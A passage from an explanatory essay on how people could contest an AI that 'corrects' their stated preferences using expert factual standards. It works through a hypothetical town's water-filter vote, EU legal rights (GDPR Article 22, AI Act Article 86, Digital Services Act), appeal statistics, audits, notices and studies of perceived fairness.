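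Stewart's main complaint is that most rules require only an explanation. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 knows what the system decided but can't tell whether the score was right. He examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 120 of them resolved. People who obtained at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11.

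Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which claimants manage to get evidence, so this comparison doesn't show that evidence wins cases. He also coded every case himself, and 11 is a small number. But a lack of evidence can plausibly defeat a challenge. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant in Wisconsin couldn't verify the risk score that a court had considered when sentencing him, and he lost. In another case, the American agency that enforces employment law could compare a hiring algorithm's decisions across many applicants, and found that the algorithm rejected older people. The company settled for $365,000.

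Evidence also isn't enough unless a rule entitles the claimant to win. All six cases against online platforms failed even though the claimants had full access to the evidence, because American law shields platforms from liability for much of what users post. Similarly, Rosa could prove that the AI had misread her and still lose if the town had never promised to count people's preferences accurately.

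Stewart proposes letting people submit altered inputs to a system and see whether the result changes, which doesn't require the company to reveal how its model works. If Rosa reran her record with the AI's own estimate of 12%, the system would count her as wanting the filter. Changing her age or address shouldn't affect the result. If it did, she would have found a fault that a written explanation probably wouldn't mention.

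*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) similarly distinguishes explanations that describe a decision from those that justify it. "The AI multiplied 1% by 1,000" describes how the AI reached a loss of 10. To dispute the correction properly, Rosa needs to know why the town uses the assessors' 1% and not her 20%.

Kaminski and Urban compare existing procedures for contesting decisions, including the American system for disputed credit-card charges. A customer has 60 days to object in writing, the card company must settle the matter within two billing cycles (90 days at most), and the customer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. A law can fix details like these in advance, or it can set a broad standard, such as a "fair" procedure, and leave the details for later. Fixed deadlines would stop a town from delaying its response to a challenge until it had spent the money,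 but it is harder to write a rule for whether the evidence supports a correction.

### Which corrections does European law reach?

The European Union gives people more rights against automated decisions than most places do, but it wrote those rights with loans, jobs and deleted posts in mind.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company makes such a decision under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, the person can demand human involvement, give their own view and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. In 2025, it held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested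 that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to Stewart's idea.

Rosa would probably struggle to use Article 22. The decision about the filter concerns a whole town, and the Director makes it, although his role might not count for much if he always followed the AI's tally. Article 22 would fit better if a personal assistant refused to order her medicine because it judged her belief about the medicine false. The same regulation lets people see the data an organisation holds about them and have inaccurate data put right. Rosa could ask for her record and object that it is inaccurate to list her as not wanting a filter. The town might reply that the entry accurately records what she would want at 1%, and it is unclear who would win in court.

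Article 86 of the AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems and that significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a human makes the final decision, but it doesn't provide a hearing or remedy. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must at least be good enough for people to challenge the decision effectively.

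It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. The EU postponed parts of the Act in July 2026, but Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among them, so Article 86 has applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying the relevant systems apply only from 2 December 2027, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so it does not have to give an explanation.

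Even after 2027, Article 86 would do little for Happyville. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI used as a safety component in supplying water, but Article 86 expressly excludes that entry. The list also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits and services, so Rosa would have a stronger claim if the town used AI to refuse her financial help to buy a filter.

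The Digital Services Act (2022) comes closest to having all the elements. When an online platform removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must give the user a statement of reasons that covers the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation, the law or term of service the user allegedly broke, and how to appeal. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone. The user can also go to a certified outside body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

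| Law | What triggers it | What the person gets | Would it reach Rosa's corrected preference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulation, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a serious effect on a person | Human involvement and a chance to contest | Probably not in a vote for the whole town |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A harmful decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation | No, though it might cover a refusal of public help |
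| Digital Services Act | A platform restricts a post or an account | Reasons, a complaint procedure and an outside body | No, unless a platform restricts her posts about the water |

None of these provisions was designed for corrections made in conversation either. If a chatbot talks Rosa out of wanting the filter, it has answered her without making a decision about her.

### What do appeals reveal about mistakes?

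Nobody publishes figures on appeals against corrected preferences, so the nearest evidence comes from content moderation appeals. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems since 2024. The platforms reversed around 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

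These figures suggest that a second look often changes the result. They don't show that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Platforms made billions of decisions over the same period, so users challenged only a small share. Some reversals also have nothing to do with the merits. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, decides for the user by default if the platform doesn't supply the material the centre needs.

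Suppose 5% of the 940 corrected residents in Happyville appeal and 30% of those appeals succeed. That makes 47 appeals and 14 reversals. If the other 893 corrections were all sound, the AI would have made only 14 mistakes. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would have made about 268 more that nobody had noticed. Nobody can tell from the appeals alone which is the case, so somebody also has to check a random sample of the unchallenged corrections.

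A corrected preference is also harder to notice than a deleted post, because people can see that their post is gone, but Rosa would learn about her correction only from the town. A low number of appeals might therefore mean either that the AI was doing well or that people weren't reading its notices.

### Safeguards that don't depend on an appeal

Asking Rosa what she would want at 1% before correcting her would catch many of the AI's errors about her beliefs and values before they affected anything. The AI also needs a rule for people who don't answer. If it treats silence as agreement, asking becomes a formality. If it keeps the stated preference of everyone who stays silent, a resident can block the correction by ignoring the message. The second rule seems better for most decisions, since a person who hasn't replied hasn't accepted the correction, but it means that preferences based on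 false beliefs will still be counted.

Publishing the totals before and after correction would protect people who never read their notices. Happyville's figures could be very short, assuming that everyone would want the filter at 12%:

| Chance of illness used | Residents counted as wanting the filter |
|---|---|
| Each resident's own figure | 1,000 |
| The AI's estimate, 12% | 1,000 |
| The experts' estimate, 1% | 60 |

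This shows readers that the choice of standard decided the result, and it helps prevent the loss of dissent when a later model learns from corrected records. The uncorrected total does not change, and a rule to retest the water when enough people want a filter should use that total.

Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected totals can create two problems. A newspaper may report the uncorrected figure as what the town "really" wants, which makes it politically harder to act on the corrected one. If the town published totals street by street, neighbours on a short street could also work out who had said what. The town can fix the second problem by reporting totals only for large groups. It probably has to accept the first, because letting officials withhold the uncorrected figure would also let them hide a bad correction.

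Corrections can be given expiry dates in case the facts change. Marchal and colleagues worry about AI systems that keep spreading conclusions after their premises have become obsolete. The WHO's denial that COVID-19 was airborne became such a premise. Suppose an AI had relied on it on 1 April 2020 to correct a school that wanted air filters. If corrections expired after 90 days, the AI would have had to justify this one again four times before the WHO changed its position at the end of April 2021. Each review would have helped only if the AI had also considered the scientists who disagreed with the WHO. The AI would also have to start each review from the school's original request, because otherwise it would be using its earlier correction to check that same correction.

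Publishing each version of the factual standard, as Kazeev and Phan recommend, also lets the town trace which corrections a mistake affected. If every correction record includes the version number, and an appeal shows that version 2 overlooked an important study, the town can find and reopen all 940 corrections that relied on that version. Without version numbers, Rosa might win her appeal while the corrections of 939 neighbours, based on the same faulty evidence, stayed in place.

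Outside auditors could check the random sample of unchallenged corrections and rerun some of the calculations. They could also plant test cases, such as a fictional resident with a true but unpopular belief, to see whether the AI wrongly corrects her. The 2026 amendments, published on EUR-Lex, allow the EU's AI Office to appoint independent experts and auditors and to order companies to give access to their systems. These powers cover only systems the AI Office supervises directly, mainly those built on a company's own general-purpose model or part of a very large online platform. Auditors should also publish the factual standard they used to judge a correction wrong.

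### What about people who appeal because of the same false belief?

If the assessors are right, most appeals in Happyville will come from people who are wrong about the water. That is no reason to refuse to hear them, since the panel can read an appeal without adopting the belief behind it. It can also hear one case on the water for all 940 residents, then ask for new evidence from anyone who appeals again.

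It is harder to say what should happen while the panel decides. If residents' stated preferences count again as soon as they appeal, 441 letters are enough to get the filter, whatever the evidence. If the corrections stand, the town may leave people drinking dangerous water for months. Suppose the town could rent filters during a three-month review for a quarter of the yearly cost, or 25 per household. If the experts are right, the filters would prevent an expected loss of 2.50, so renting them would waste 22.50. If the residents are right, the filters would prevent an expected loss of 50, for a gain of 25. The possible waste and gain are about equal, so a panel that thought the experts were far more likely to be right would not rent the filters. Waiting for the panel's decision would make more sense for a choice that nobody could undo, such as closing the town's only other well.

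### Who judges the appeal?

An appeal over whether a belief is false seems to need another judge of the facts, whose decision someone could also appeal. But only some appeals raise the question on which the assessors and the residents disagree.

| What Rosa disputes | Who is well placed to judge it | Whom the answer affects |
|---|---|---|
| Whether she really believes the risk is 20% | Rosa | Rosa |
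| What she would want if the risk were 1% | Rosa | Rosa |
| How dangerous the water is | Toxicologists who took no part in the original tests | All 940 corrected residents |
| Whether the town should use the experts' figure at all | The voters or their council | The whole town |

Someone still has to judge appeals about the water, and no procedure can guarantee that the judge is right. Courts have the same problem, but they stop allowing appeals at some point. A town can appoint toxicologists as judges who are unlikely to make the same mistakes as the assessors, for example because they use a different method, and it can let residents help choose them.

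Rosa might not answer the second row sincerely, as with the choice between radon and the waste site. If all 940 residents claimed to want the filter at 1%, the AI could correct nobody. The panel could look for other signs of how much Rosa fears illness, but prying into her life to catch a lie might do more harm than believing her.

Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* observes that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more errors. To see when this might happen, suppose (the numbers are invented) that the AI is right about the water but has misread what 94 of the 940 residents value, and that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the AI's.

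| Who appeals | Wrong results if the reviewer is right 90% of the time | Wrong results if the reviewer is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 94 | 94 |
| Everyone the AI misread, and a tenth of the others | 18 | 71 |
| All 940 | 94 | 376 |

Review works well in the middle row because the people who appeal are those with good grounds. If everyone appeals, the reviewer replaces the AI, and the town gains only if the reviewer is more accurate. Detailed correction records therefore make appeals better founded as well as easier, since a resident who can see that the AI understood her has less reason to appeal. This is an argument against reviewing every correction automatically, and for training the reviewers.

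### Would anyone read the notices?

Happyville's AI might send Rosa one notice a year. If a personal assistant corrected dozens of her small preferences a day and sent a notice for each, she would have trouble finding the important notices and would soon dismiss them all, as most people do with cookie banners.

CISAC's *Challenging the Machine*, on government AI in the United States, says the chance to challenge a decision should be "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". One way to do this is to send people a separate notice only when corrections changed what they received, and to list the other corrections on a page they can open at any time. For a collective decision, the test for sending a notice has to be whether all the corrections together changed the outcome, because no single correction ever will. The notice could be two sentences with a link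 to the full record: "You asked for a filter. We counted you as not wanting one, because ten independent experts put the risk at 1%, not 20%."

Someone still has to set the threshold for a separate notice, and a developer that disliked complaints could set it high. Auditors could check how many people open the notices, and whether those who do can say afterwards what the AI changed. Until somebody runs such tests, the best length and frequency for notices are guesswork.

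### Does a right to appeal make people feel fairly treated?

In a large online experiment published in 2020, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios compared several ways of appealing decisions to take down social media content with having no appeal. None of them made participants see the decision as fairer, see the system as more accountable or trustworthy, or feel more in control.

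In a more encouraging 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 people a scenario in which an algorithm decides on loan applications. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when applicants could contest the decision, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight had any effect. The two studies differ in subject and design, so it isn't clear which better predicts how residents would react to a corrected preference. Both also measured feelings, and an appeal can fix a mistake even if the person who appealed resents having had to.

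Participants' appeals in the 2020 experiment may help explain the result. Beyond the decision in front of them, many objected to the aim of moderating content, to letting a machine do it, and to the inconsistency of the whole system. A form for appealing a single decision can't resolve these objections. Many people in Happyville would probably write the same kind of appeal. Rosa may accept that the AI recorded her belief correctly and applied the experts' figure correctly, but still object that nobody asked the town before choosing the experts. A review panel can only pass that complaint on, so the town also needs a regular vote on the factual standard.
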